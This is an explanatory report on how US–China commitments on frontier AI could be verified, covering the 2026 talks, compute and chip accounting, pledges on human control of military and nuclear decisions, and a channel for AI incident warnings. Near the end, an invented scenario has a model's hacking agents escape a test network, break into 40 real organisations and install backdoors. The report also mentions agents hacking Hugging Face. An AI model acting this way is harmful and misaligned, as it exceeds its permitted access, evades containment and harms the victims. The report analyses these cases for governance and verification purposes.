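# How US–China measures on frontier AI could be verified

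## The proposed measures and what verification means

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and companies in the United States and China build the leading ones. In 2026 the two governments began official talks on the dangers of such models and agreed on a few small measures. Researchers and policy groups have proposed much larger ones, up to a halt in training. The difficulty with all of these measures is that each government would be relying on what its rival does out of its sight. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping a commitment. Its purpose is assurance, which is justified confidence that the other side is complying or that a breach would be detected in time to respond.

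### The talks of 2026

The last official AI dialogue before this year's took place in May 2024, under President Biden, as Xiao notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Since then the steps have been these:

- May, Beijing. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington put out no matching statement at first, which the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found telling.
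- 20 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng settled on a formal dialogue and an emergency line for AI incidents, as the Hong Kong daily 信報 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Earlier that month Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, had described preparations for the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted to AI alone.
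- 23–25 September, Washington. The two presidents endorsed both ideas during Xi's state visit and set the next exchange for November. The text is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).
- 19 November, Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent added a day later that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, a remark that AsiaOne carried in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
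- 14–15 December, Miami. The G20 summit is due to bring the fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year. Trump said on 5 December that Xi will come, as Interfax reported in *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026).

This list is easy to overinterpret. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the September summit as producing no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention such an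 exchange.

The two governments also use different terms. The White House calls the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's text calls it the "AI Dialogue". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports a White House statement that both sides had agreed to adopt "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China has not adopted the term. In Xinhua's Korean-language report of the Shenzhen meeting, *中 시 주석, 트럼프 대통령과 회견* (2026), Xi speaks of AI and Trump of SI a few lines apart. Both terms refer to the same subject in these texts.

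Researchers normally use "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a hypothetical system that would far outperform people at nearly everything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses the word in this sense and proposes in detail a kind of deal that the two presidents have not discussed in public.

### The candidate measures

Eight measures are agreed or under discussion among specialists. They are ordered here by how much checking they seem to need, from least to most.

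1. Declarations: public statements of policy or intent with no provision for checking them. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is one.
2. A warning channel, over which each government would alert the other to serious AI incidents.
3. Evaluation pledges, in which developers promise to run safety evaluations, meaning tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities or behaves in dangerous ways.
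4. Release rules, which would set common conditions for putting out a new model, including as open weights (parameters published so that anyone can download and run the model).
5. Chip declarations, in which each side would list its AI chips and the data centres that hold them.
6. A limit on training compute, the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model.
7. A moratorium on training more powerful models.
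8. Limits on using AI to do AI research.

The two governments have agreed on the first two, at least in outline. Most of the second half of the list appears in some form in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training, track chips to enforce the cap and restrict dangerous AI research, while leaving today's safe applications in use. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the two countries to "pace the frontier" together so that methods of controlling AI have time to catch up. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

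The measures are ordered by how much each depends on verification, not by how hard it would be to verify. A declaration comes first because nobody proposes to verify it, though it might be among the hardest to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) examined several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It concluded that states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. The prospects were much worse for detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive domains such as weapons, because of severe political obstacles. Verifying limits on AI in the other side's weapons would therefore be harder than verifying a cap on training.

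### When the risk of being caught is enough

Suppose a government has made a promise and now sees an advantage in secretly breaking it. Call the gain from cheating G, the loss it would suffer on being caught L, and the chance of being caught p. Cheating brings G and costs L with probability p, so on average it is worth G − pL. The government does better to comply when

p × L > G

or, put differently, when p is greater than G divided by L. This assumes that a cheat keeps the gain even after exposure. Where exposure wipes out the gain as well, a somewhat lower p will do.

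The following example applies the condition to invented numbers. A government has accepted a limit on training and is considering a secret run that would exceed it. The resulting model is worth 10 to the government, in arbitrary units. If caught, it would lose 40, because the rival would also abandon the limit and cut off trade that the government needs. To deter the run, the rival therefore needs a chance of detection above 25 per cent. If its satellites and intelligence services have a 30 per cent chance of finding such a run within a year, p × L is 12, which is more than 10, and the government complies.

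Now suppose the promise is the same but the secret run takes only four months, which leaves less time to catch it. Once the model exists, the cheating side may be far enough ahead to ignore any penalty, so only detection during those four months counts. If the risk of discovery is constant through the year, the chance of detection over four months is about 11 per cent. The expected loss drops to 4.5, and cheating becomes worthwhile. To deter the shorter run, the rival would need either surveillance that would catch a year-long run 58 per cent of the time or a penalty of about 90 instead of 40.

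No government can measure these quantities. G and L are judgments made by the other side's leaders, who may set G so high that no believable penalty outweighs it if they think the next model will bring a decisive military advantage. Deterrence depends on the p that the tempted party believes, so a state that conceals how well it can detect cheating gets little deterrence from that ability. L also depends on whether the injured side would act on what it found, and governments are slow to abandon an agreement over ambiguous evidence. Frequent false alarms from a monitoring system make this worse, because a state that does cheat can point to them as an excuse.

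Verification also has purposes beyond deterrence. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, lists deterrence alongside detecting breaches and building confidence by letting parties demonstrate that they comply. A government that is keeping its word benefits from being able to show it, because its rival may otherwise cheat out of fear of being cheated. Showing compliance is straightforward for some promises and close to impossible for others.

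### Proving that nothing is happening

A developer who claims to have tested a model before release can provide a record of the test, including its date and results, and perhaps a witness. The record might be false or the test inadequate, but there is something specific to examine. A government that claims *not* to be training a forbidden model has no comparable evidence to provide. Even if an inspection of one data centre finds no violation, the training could be happening at another, possibly an undeclared site. An undeclared site is a data centre that a party has hidden from the other side or left off its declaration.

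The usual solution is to replace the negative claim with many positive ones. If a country can account for what nearly all of its AI chips are doing, only the remaining chips are in doubt, and an outsider can calculate what those could do at worst. Many proposals therefore start with computing hardware. Checking the models themselves would be more direct, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board judges that current techniques for looking inside a model cannot reliably verify its workings to another party. Chips are easier to check because frontier training needs huge numbers of them, they sit in large, conspicuous buildings, and people can count them. Chips are also far harder to copy than data or algorithms, and one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced ones.

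The calculation itself is simple. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts, and

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × time in seconds.

If 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run at 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days (of 86,400 seconds each), they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. Chips run well below capacity because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

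An outsider would know some of these four factors better than others. A chip's speed is usually public, but it varies with the number format, so any treaty limit would have to specify one. A building's size and power supply give a rough idea of how many chips are inside. It is difficult to tell from a distance how much of the chips' capacity is being used or when a particular run began. Because the factors are multiplied together, their errors compound. If a rival can establish only that the site above has 80,000 to 120,000 chips, running at 25 to 50 per cent of capacity for 60 to 120 days, its estimate ranges from about 1 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The rival could not tell whether the site had complied with a limit of 3 × 10²⁶, which falls within that range.

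Another limitation is that the formula applies to any workload, meaning the computing job a group of chips is doing. Chips that spend 100 days answering users' questions may perform as many operations as chips that spend them training a new model. Counting hardware can therefore establish the most a country could have trained, but not what it did train.

Small gaps in the accounting for chips matter too. If a country has a million such chips and can show what 97 per cent of them are doing, the other 30,000, running at the same 40 per cent of capacity, could complete the 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about eleven months. A small hidden stock has to run for a long time, however, which gives the other side longer to find it. The hidden hardware could also be abroad, because developers can rent data-centre capacity in other countries, a loophole that the UN Scientific Advisory Board also points out.

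### What openness gives away

Governments are unlikely to open their data centres to each other, although doing so would reduce most of these problems. Even a government acting in good faith might refuse, because the information inspectors need can also expose secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes this as a "transparency-security tradeoff" and considers it most acute where basic facts, such as the location or capacity of computing sites, could expose other strategically sensitive information. A list of data centres would help inspectors but also anyone planning sabotage. Power records detailed enough to reveal a training run would show a competitor when the next model is coming. An inspector with access to the model itself might be able to steal it or learn the methods that made it good.

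Current US policy could give China good reason to refuse to declare its chips, even if it fully intended to honour whatever limit came with the declaration. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent guessed that China's own chip effort was "probably many years behind". An honest declaration would replace that guess with a figure and show Washington where its controls were working and where chips were getting past them. American developers have a similar worry about disclosing information to China, because they could lose their lead.

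Engineers have some ways to ease the conflict, each with a weakness. Confidential computing, a feature of the newest chips, lets two parties run an agreed program on private data from each (a model from one, say, and test questions from the other) and learn only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that this would withstand every state-level attacker. Tamper-detecting meters fitted to existing machines could report power use and traffic between chips, but not what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues outline a combination of narrow-purpose verification hardware in ordinary data centres and a special data centre, verified by both sides, that can run privacy-preserving computations. Somebody would have to build all of this, and the two governments would have to trust it.

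### Ways of checking, and what to ask of each measure

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, a group of Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how broad governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims, and discusses three complementary approaches to checking them: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The researchers acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements will need more research and testing, along with the involvement of public authorities and industry. Although the paper commits neither government to anything, it is modestly encouraging that researchers from both countries jointly set out a common range of options.

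In the ordinary sense of the words, oversight relies on people and institutions, such as auditors with access to a company's records or employees who are legally protected when they report a breach. Proof relies on evidence that is hard to fake, whoever supplies it, such as a cryptographic audit trail of a training run. Infrastructure relies on the chips and the buildings that house them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's methods (human-led audits, software mechanisms, hardware mechanisms and whistleblower protections) fit these three categories fairly well.

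Oversight is the most familiar of the three, but it requires the most trust in the overseer, and rivals would struggle to agree on a neutral auditor. Hardware checks could reduce the need for trust, but experts disagree widely about whether they are feasible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected estimates for hardware checks useful between states, and they range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Even on the optimistic view, sophisticated checks built into chips would take a few years to reach enough of the world's computing power. The Board therefore expects any system to begin with simpler methods such as audit trails and self-reports, which come from the party being checked.

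Which approach suits a given measure depends on the answers to four questions.

*What is promised?* Wording such as "guard against safety risks" cannot be checked until somebody says which actions it forbids or requires.

Some breaches of the measures are single visible events, such as releasing a model without the agreed tests. Others, such as a secret training run, may look from outside like ordinary data centre activity.

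Each side could monitor the other unaided, using public information and national technical means (a state's own ways of watching another from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence). These methods need nobody's permission, so they provide the minimum level of verification for every measure.

Verification methods differ in how much further access they need. Self-reports need the least. Hardware-based checks need more, because they collect evidence about computing work from the chips themselves or from devices attached to them. On-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit the places where a commitment applies, is the most intrusive. Managed access makes it less so by setting agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets. The AI provisions from the Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen meetings contain no arrangement for inspectors of any kind.

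## The pledge on human control of nuclear weapons and military action

The lightest of the eight measures is a promise that people, not machines, will make certain military decisions. At Lima, Peru, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that statement. The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 covers military action in general, but what is known of it comes from a television interview with Treasury Secretary Bessent.

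### What the two governments wrote down

The American and Chinese texts from Lima agree almost word for word. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The next sentence calls for prudence in developing military AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the nuclear sentence but not the one on military AI. A few hours later, a spokesperson included both in the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

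The two governments affirmed a need, which is weaker than undertaking to do something. The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, so readers have to infer the connection from the paragraph around it. Each government also published its own account rather than a joint document. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, nonetheless called the pledge an agreement, and the first statement of its kind between the two countries, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

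China seems to have needed some persuading. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* mentions that China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the first Chinese readout put the sentence at the very end of its main body, and thought this might reflect reluctance. At Sullivan's briefing, a reporter recalled that China had recently refused to sign a document from a meeting in Seoul on keeping AI out of nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan said only that the two sides had not had this agreement a year earlier and now did.

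Shenzhen produced no comparable text. Bessent described the understanding to the broadcaster CNBC, and the quotations that AsiaOne carried contain three different promises:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the AI makes.
- The AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- No major military operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

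These differences affect which weapons a rule would prohibit. Some warships carry guns that can fire automatically at an incoming missile, faster than a sailor could react. If the gun's software counts as AI, the gun breaks a rule about "any" military decision but not a rule about major operations. If an officer orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets for a week, the swarm complies with a rule about *launching* operations, although most people would call it autonomous.

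The Chinese account does not show which version Xi accepted, if any. Xinhua's report of the meeting attributes the call to keep AI under human control to Xi alone and does not mention military decisions. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi had used much the same phrase at the White House in September, so its reappearance in Shenzhen is weak evidence of a new understanding. Trump himself said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

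The leaders could easily have put the understanding in writing in the joint declaration that Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued the same day. Xinhua published the full text as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its paragraph on nuclear weapons repeats that a nuclear war must never be fought and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but does not mention AI or include the Lima sentence. Eight days after Bessent's interview, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

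### Why nobody outside would see a breach

A decision to use nuclear weapons follows several other steps. Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, officers judge whether it is real, and advisers present options. The leader then chooses, and crews carry out the order. Software could take over most of these steps and still leave the choice to the leader. A missile takes only about half an hour to fly between China and the United States, and the president may have less than ten minutes left when a warning arrives. If a system then reported with 97 per cent confidence that an attack was under way and recommended a single response, a president who approved it would still formally have made the decision.

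The best-known case of a person stopping a nuclear alarm happened at one of the steps before the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged the alarm to be false and reported it as such. Petrov had no authority to use nuclear weapons, so a country that replaced officers like him with software could still claim to honour the Lima sentence, which covers only "the decision to use".

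American policy at the time went further than what the two presidents affirmed in Lima. A month earlier, as GZERO Media notes, the Biden administration had issued a national security memorandum with its own prohibition. The accompanying rules required people to stay involved in informing and executing the president's decision, as well as in making it.

The pledge is even looser for conventional operations. An officer who approves 240 targets in an eight-hour shift has two minutes for each, which might be enough to look at an image and ask a question. At 2,400 targets, the officer has twelve seconds for each and is probably just pressing a button. In both cases, the log would show a named human approving every strike. Armies can move from the first case to the second without a new weapon, by shortening the review time or changing a setting from "wait for approval" to "fire unless somebody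 objects".

National technical means are of little use for detecting changes like these. Satellites can count missile silos and follow submarines in and out of port, but a launcher looks the same whether a person or a program controls it. Intercepted messages or a well-placed spy might reveal a change in procedure, but no government could rely on having either. Public sources help somewhat, but they help Beijing more than Washington because Congress debates American nuclear policy in the open, while China's military publishes much less.

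Combat would provide a little more evidence. If drones keep choosing and hitting targets after jamming has cut their radio links, nobody is approving each strike. But this evidence comes only after the strikes, and a human may still have ordered the operation. Evidence from a nuclear launch would come too late to be useful, and it would not show who or what had decided to launch.

To do better, inspectors would need to examine the software and procedures of the command system itself, and to do so repeatedly, since an update could replace the approved program the day after they left. Neither state would allow this. Beyond the ordinary reasons for secrecy, an enemy who knew exactly how a launch order travels could try to block it, and a country that feared losing its ability to retaliate would have more reason to fire early. Managed access would not help much, because the commitment concerns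 the most sensitive part of the system.

As a more limited demonstration, each side could show the other a physical switch that a person must turn before a launch order can go out. This would be evidence that a person operates the switch, but it would not show how long that person has to think, who supplies their information, or whether an order could bypass the switch.

### The 1998 pledge on missile targets

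The two countries have made a promise of this kind before. In Beijing in June 1998, Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin announced that their countries would not target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other. China had previously wanted a mutual promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States would not give that promise, but both countries could accept the targeting pledge.

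A missile's target is stored as coordinates in a computer, and its crew "detargets" the missile by removing them or replacing them with a point in the ocean. Satellites cannot observe this change, and an inspector's confirmation of it could soon be out of date, because crews can load a new target in minutes. The pledge therefore offered no protection against a deliberate attack. The United States had made the same arrangement with Russia in 1994, so extending it to China required little practical change.

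The announcement had some value. A missile aimed at the ocean should land there if it is launched by accident, and each side gets that safety benefit by retargeting its own missiles, without having to trust the other. It also let the two leaders make a friendly gesture at a summit. But in a later crisis, neither government could tell from the announcement whether the other's missiles were still aimed away.

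Human control is probably harder to reverse than a set of target coordinates, because it depends on training, equipment and lines of authority that take months or years to change. A sudden breach is therefore less likely, but a gradual one is no easier to detect. The political commitment may not last as long as these arrangements. When reporters asked Sullivan whether there was any assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry out the Lima agreement, the answer was "No, obviously not".

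### Does a promise like this need verification?

The pledge could arguably hold without verification. The chance of detection is close to zero, so fear of being caught cannot deter cheating. The pledge therefore holds only if cheating brings no gain, which seems plausible for the decision to use nuclear weapons. A leader who handed that decision to a machine would risk starting a war by mistake and would give up the greatest power of the office. Neither an American president nor the Chinese Communist Party, which insists on its command of the army, has an obvious reason to want that. Sullivan told reporters that there was no imminent risk of anyone handing over that decision.

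This argument is good, but it depends on the incentives staying as they are. A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike may want retaliation to happen without them. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose in the 1980s. It would have passed launch authority to a small crew in a protected bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. By most accounts, people still had a role, but not the one that "human control" suggests. Western specialists described the system publicly only in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. So a nuclear power has already had a motive to automate much of this chain, and it kept the system largely secret for years.

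The argument is much weaker for the Shenzhen understanding. In conventional war, speed wins battles, and waiting for a person takes time. If one navy suspects that the other's drones no longer wait for approval, it has a strong reason to stop waiting too, even if both would prefer to keep people in charge. Assurance would be most valuable in this situation, but neither side can provide it. Harack and colleagues' pessimism about checking AI in mobile military devices applies fully here. The pressure to act faster than an opponent is itself a form of competition, although Bessent told CNBC that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

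Critics of unverifiable promises also argue that such promises carry almost no information. A pledge is informative to the extent that a government planning to break it would find it awkward to make. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Beijing intends to keep humans in charge, and that a sincere government would certainly make the pledge. If an insincere government would make it 95 times out of 100, because it would give up nothing by doing so, then hearing the pledge raises Washington's estimate only to about 71 per cent. If an insincere government would make it just half the time, the estimate rises to about 82 per cent.

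China's slowness to agree in 2024 is doubtful evidence that it gave something up by making the pledge. China reportedly objected to nuclear arms talks in general, and that objection would have been just as strong whether or not it intended to keep the promise. The delay is therefore little guide to what China plans to do with AI.

The other worry is that the pledge could give politicians and the public false confidence. Military planners are unlikely to be fooled, since their job is to assume the worst and neither side has given them anything to rely on. But Bessent counted the understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip, and a government that has already claimed such a success may feel less need to negotiate a text. An unverifiable pledge can also make a crisis worse. If one side accuses the other of letting machines choose targets, neither can show whether the charge is true.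 Daryl Kimball of the US-based Arms Control Association welcomed the Shenzhen declaration's line on nuclear war but told Reuters that "much more than rhetoric" was necessary. The same criticism applies to the AI pledges, for which even less has been put in writing.

On balance, the Lima sentence looks worth having. Both governments already have reason to keep to it, and it is too narrow for either to gain much by pretending to. The Shenzhen understanding is more ambitious but so far much less useful, because the two governments have not agreed on its wording and so cannot keep to the same rule.

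### What a declaration can still do

A public promise sets a norm, which makes later departures harder to defend. The United States, Britain and France jointly committed in 2022 to human control over nuclear use. When China affirmed the principle at Lima, Russia became the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty that had not done so. This is another reason to regret the omission from the Shenzhen declaration, since Putin was there to sign it. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration's decisions. Even without enforcement, a government that has endorsed a norm must at least explain itself to allies and to its own officials when it changes course.

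The pledge's most practical effect may be on those officials. An officer who thinks a new system leaves too little time for review can point to what the president promised, and so can whoever writes the requirements for the next early-warning computer. For the pledge to have this effect, each government has to turn it into orders, with definitions and someone responsible for enforcing them. American rules of this sort are partly public. If China has issued equivalent orders, publishing even a summary would give Washington specific claims to compare with later evidence, though the summary would have the weaknesses of any self-report.

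Sullivan defended the Lima statement by saying that talks on nuclear risk must start somewhere, with basic principles, and build from there. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) reported at the time that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow. Two years on, the subject has come back in a broader form, which is some progress, but it is less precise and has no common text. Several improvements would need no access to either country's command systems. The two governments could publish the Shenzhen understanding in identical words and define a "major" operation. They could extend the Lima sentence to cover officers who judge whether an attack is real, as Petrov did. Their militaries could also explain to each other what they mean by human control, since Sullivan said, according to the Lowy Institute, that the details would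 need significant work through military channels.

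## The channel for AI incident warnings

The US and Chinese governments each published a one-sentence text on the channel for AI incidents, in nearly the same words. The Shenzhen understanding has no such matching text. In the version that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published on 26 September 2026, the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's version, quoted alongside China's in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), has "SI" in place of "AI". Neither version covers who will run the channel, what counts as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

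### What Bessent has added

Most of the detail about the channel comes from Treasury Secretary Bessent. In a speech on 10 November, he presented the wider dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. As part of this dialogue, the channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to the summary of the speech in Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

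It is unclear which incidents qualify. In September Bessent spoke of those that could threaten national security. He then told the news site Axios that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks, as Brown reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026). If a criminal gang downloads a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack an American hospital, Beijing may know nothing about it. A similar problem arises in Bessent's own example, in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American developer Anthropic. An American company may therefore have had the evidence before any Chinese official did.

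The channel is probably not operating yet. The United States proposed it, and as of 21 September Beijing had not said whether it accepted (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The joint announcement came five days later. Yet in the Axios interview, published on 3 October, Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. The interview may have taken place before the summit, or the two sides may have agreed on a line without agreeing how to use it. The November speech gave no start date and did not explain how the governments would handle alerts, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the line was open.

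Staffing may be the hardest gap to fill. Someone must be available at any hour to judge whether a report of a runaway agent is serious, and then to reach an official who can order a response. The Asia Society argues that neither government has one office that can do both. In Washington, the main team for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which can only make recommendations. The Treasury has influence with the president but a small staff and little history in AI. In Beijing, several ministries share responsibility for AI, and none is clearly in charge of judging frontier risks. An earlier channel, opened in Geneva in 2024, lapsed after the US administration changed. The Asia Society blames this on its staffing by generalist diplomats and White House aides.

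### Being allowed to call and having to call

Officials and reporters use "channel", "alert system" and "notification mechanism" more or less interchangeably. But for verification, it matters a great deal whether the two sides are required to use such a line or only allowed to.

If governments are allowed but not required to call, a government that never calls has broken no promise. The only thing to verify is whether the other side answers, and the caller learns that immediately. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the mechanism does not require the two sides to establish strategic trust first. That seems right for a line that neither side is obliged to use.

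A duty to notify requires a government to call whenever a certain kind of event happens. Silence can mean that the government has broken this duty or that it has nothing to report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has a reportable incident in one month out of ten and reports 60 per cent of them. After a month without a call, Washington should put the chance of an unreported incident at about 4 per cent. If Beijing reports only 20 per cent, the chance is about 8 per cent, barely below the 10 per cent that Washington would have assumed with no arrangement. Waiting longer does not settle the matter, because at this rate of incidents an honest government would have nothing to report for a whole year about 28 per cent of the time.

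The September sentence creates a channel for warnings but does not require either government to use it. Either government could therefore hide an incident without breaching it, and a lack of warnings does not assure the other that no incident has occurred.

### Earlier calls that went unanswered

Even a permitted call is useful only if the other side answers, and the record of answering is poor. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Two later cases are more instructive because they went wrong for different reasons.

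On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane, with 24 people aboard, made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base. American officials spent hours calling Chinese counterparts who did not pick up. The usual explanation is that nobody below the top leaders dared to speak until those leaders had decided what to say. A hotline between the two presidents had existed since 1998, and the two defence ministries added their own in 2008.

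On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. This time China responded, but it declined the call. Its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talks.

Better procedures might have helped in 2001, because a duty officer with standing permission to receive a message and read back agreed phrases does not have to wait for the leadership. Such procedures would not have helped in 2023, when refusing the call was the way to show displeasure. A serious AI incident could easily lead to the same kind of refusal, particularly if one side has already retaliated.

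Some calls did work. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, called General Li Zuocheng to assure him that the United States was not about to attack China, and Li took both calls. Milley was offering information that Beijing badly wanted, whereas in 2001 and 2023 the Americans wanted explanations that were embarrassing to give. If this pattern holds, the AI line should work better for volunteering a warning than for asking what happened. But a government that has just found an unknown intruder in its power grid will mostly want an explanation.

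The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If an AI incident looks like a military attack, officials may have to choose between two lines and will need to know beforehand which one the other side will answer.

### The nuclear accident convention

One existing duty to notify operates without inspectors. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish experts ruled out a leak of their own and used the wind to trace the material back to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of an accident, then announced it that evening.

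Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, to which China and the United States both belong. A state must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries at risk "forthwith" when an accident on its territory releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident. Each party must also name a contact point. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but are not required to.

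This arrangement can work without inspectors because other countries can detect the radiation from an accident. Instruments in many countries measure the air continuously, the mixture of isotopes shows what sort of facility leaked, and the weather shows roughly where. A government has little to gain by hiding a large release, since its neighbours will probably find out within days.

Detection has not always led a government to admit an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia runs the Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia denied that Mayak was the source, and no other government accepted responsibility. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to harm anyone, so Russia could also have argued that the duty to notify never applied. A country could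 make the same argument under an AI convention with a loosely worded threshold.

### An invented incident

Suppose a Chinese developer is testing how well its new model can hack. The model is supposed to attack dummy computers on a closed network, but an engineer has left an internet connection open. Over nine hours, the model's agents break into 40 real organisations, including a payroll company in Ohio and a port operator in Singapore. They copy passwords and install software that would let them return. An engineer notices the outgoing traffic and stops the test.

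This is not far-fetched. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, as Lim and Kok mention. In the invented case, the evidence would end up in several places:

| Who | What they would hold | What they could not tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full logs of the test and the model's actions | Whether every copy of the stolen passwords is gone |
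| The 40 victims | Odd logins, new files, the addresses of the attacking machines | Who was behind those machines |
| Security firms | The same tools and timing at several clients | Whether a person had ordered the attacks |
| The cloud company whose servers the agents used | Payment details and traffic records | What the customer was trying to do |

The table omits the developer's own government because it might have no information about an incident. It learns of one only if the company reports it, perhaps because domestic law requires that, or if its spies are watching the company. Governments can therefore fulfil a duty to warn each other only if information about incidents reliably reaches them from the laboratories. Lim and Kok identify the private sector's absence from the American proposal as a gap.

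The victims would probably discover some of the break-ins, though perhaps weeks later, and many companies delete detailed logs after a few months. A security firm might connect a dozen cases by their unusual speed. With help from the cloud company and American intelligence, investigators could plausibly trace the activity to a Chinese developer. They would then have good evidence that the intrusion was Chinese but very little that it was an accident. Network traces are worse than fallout for telling an accident from an attack, since nobody who measured the radiation from Chernobyl confused the two.

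The most valuable information in a warning is that the incident was unintended, which outsiders are least able to discover for themselves. It is also the easiest part to fake, since a government whose spies get caught could blame an escaped model. A report is much more believable if it arrives before any victim has noticed the incident than if it follows an accusation. Logs would also make it more believable, as would a list of all 40 victims when Washington knows of only six.

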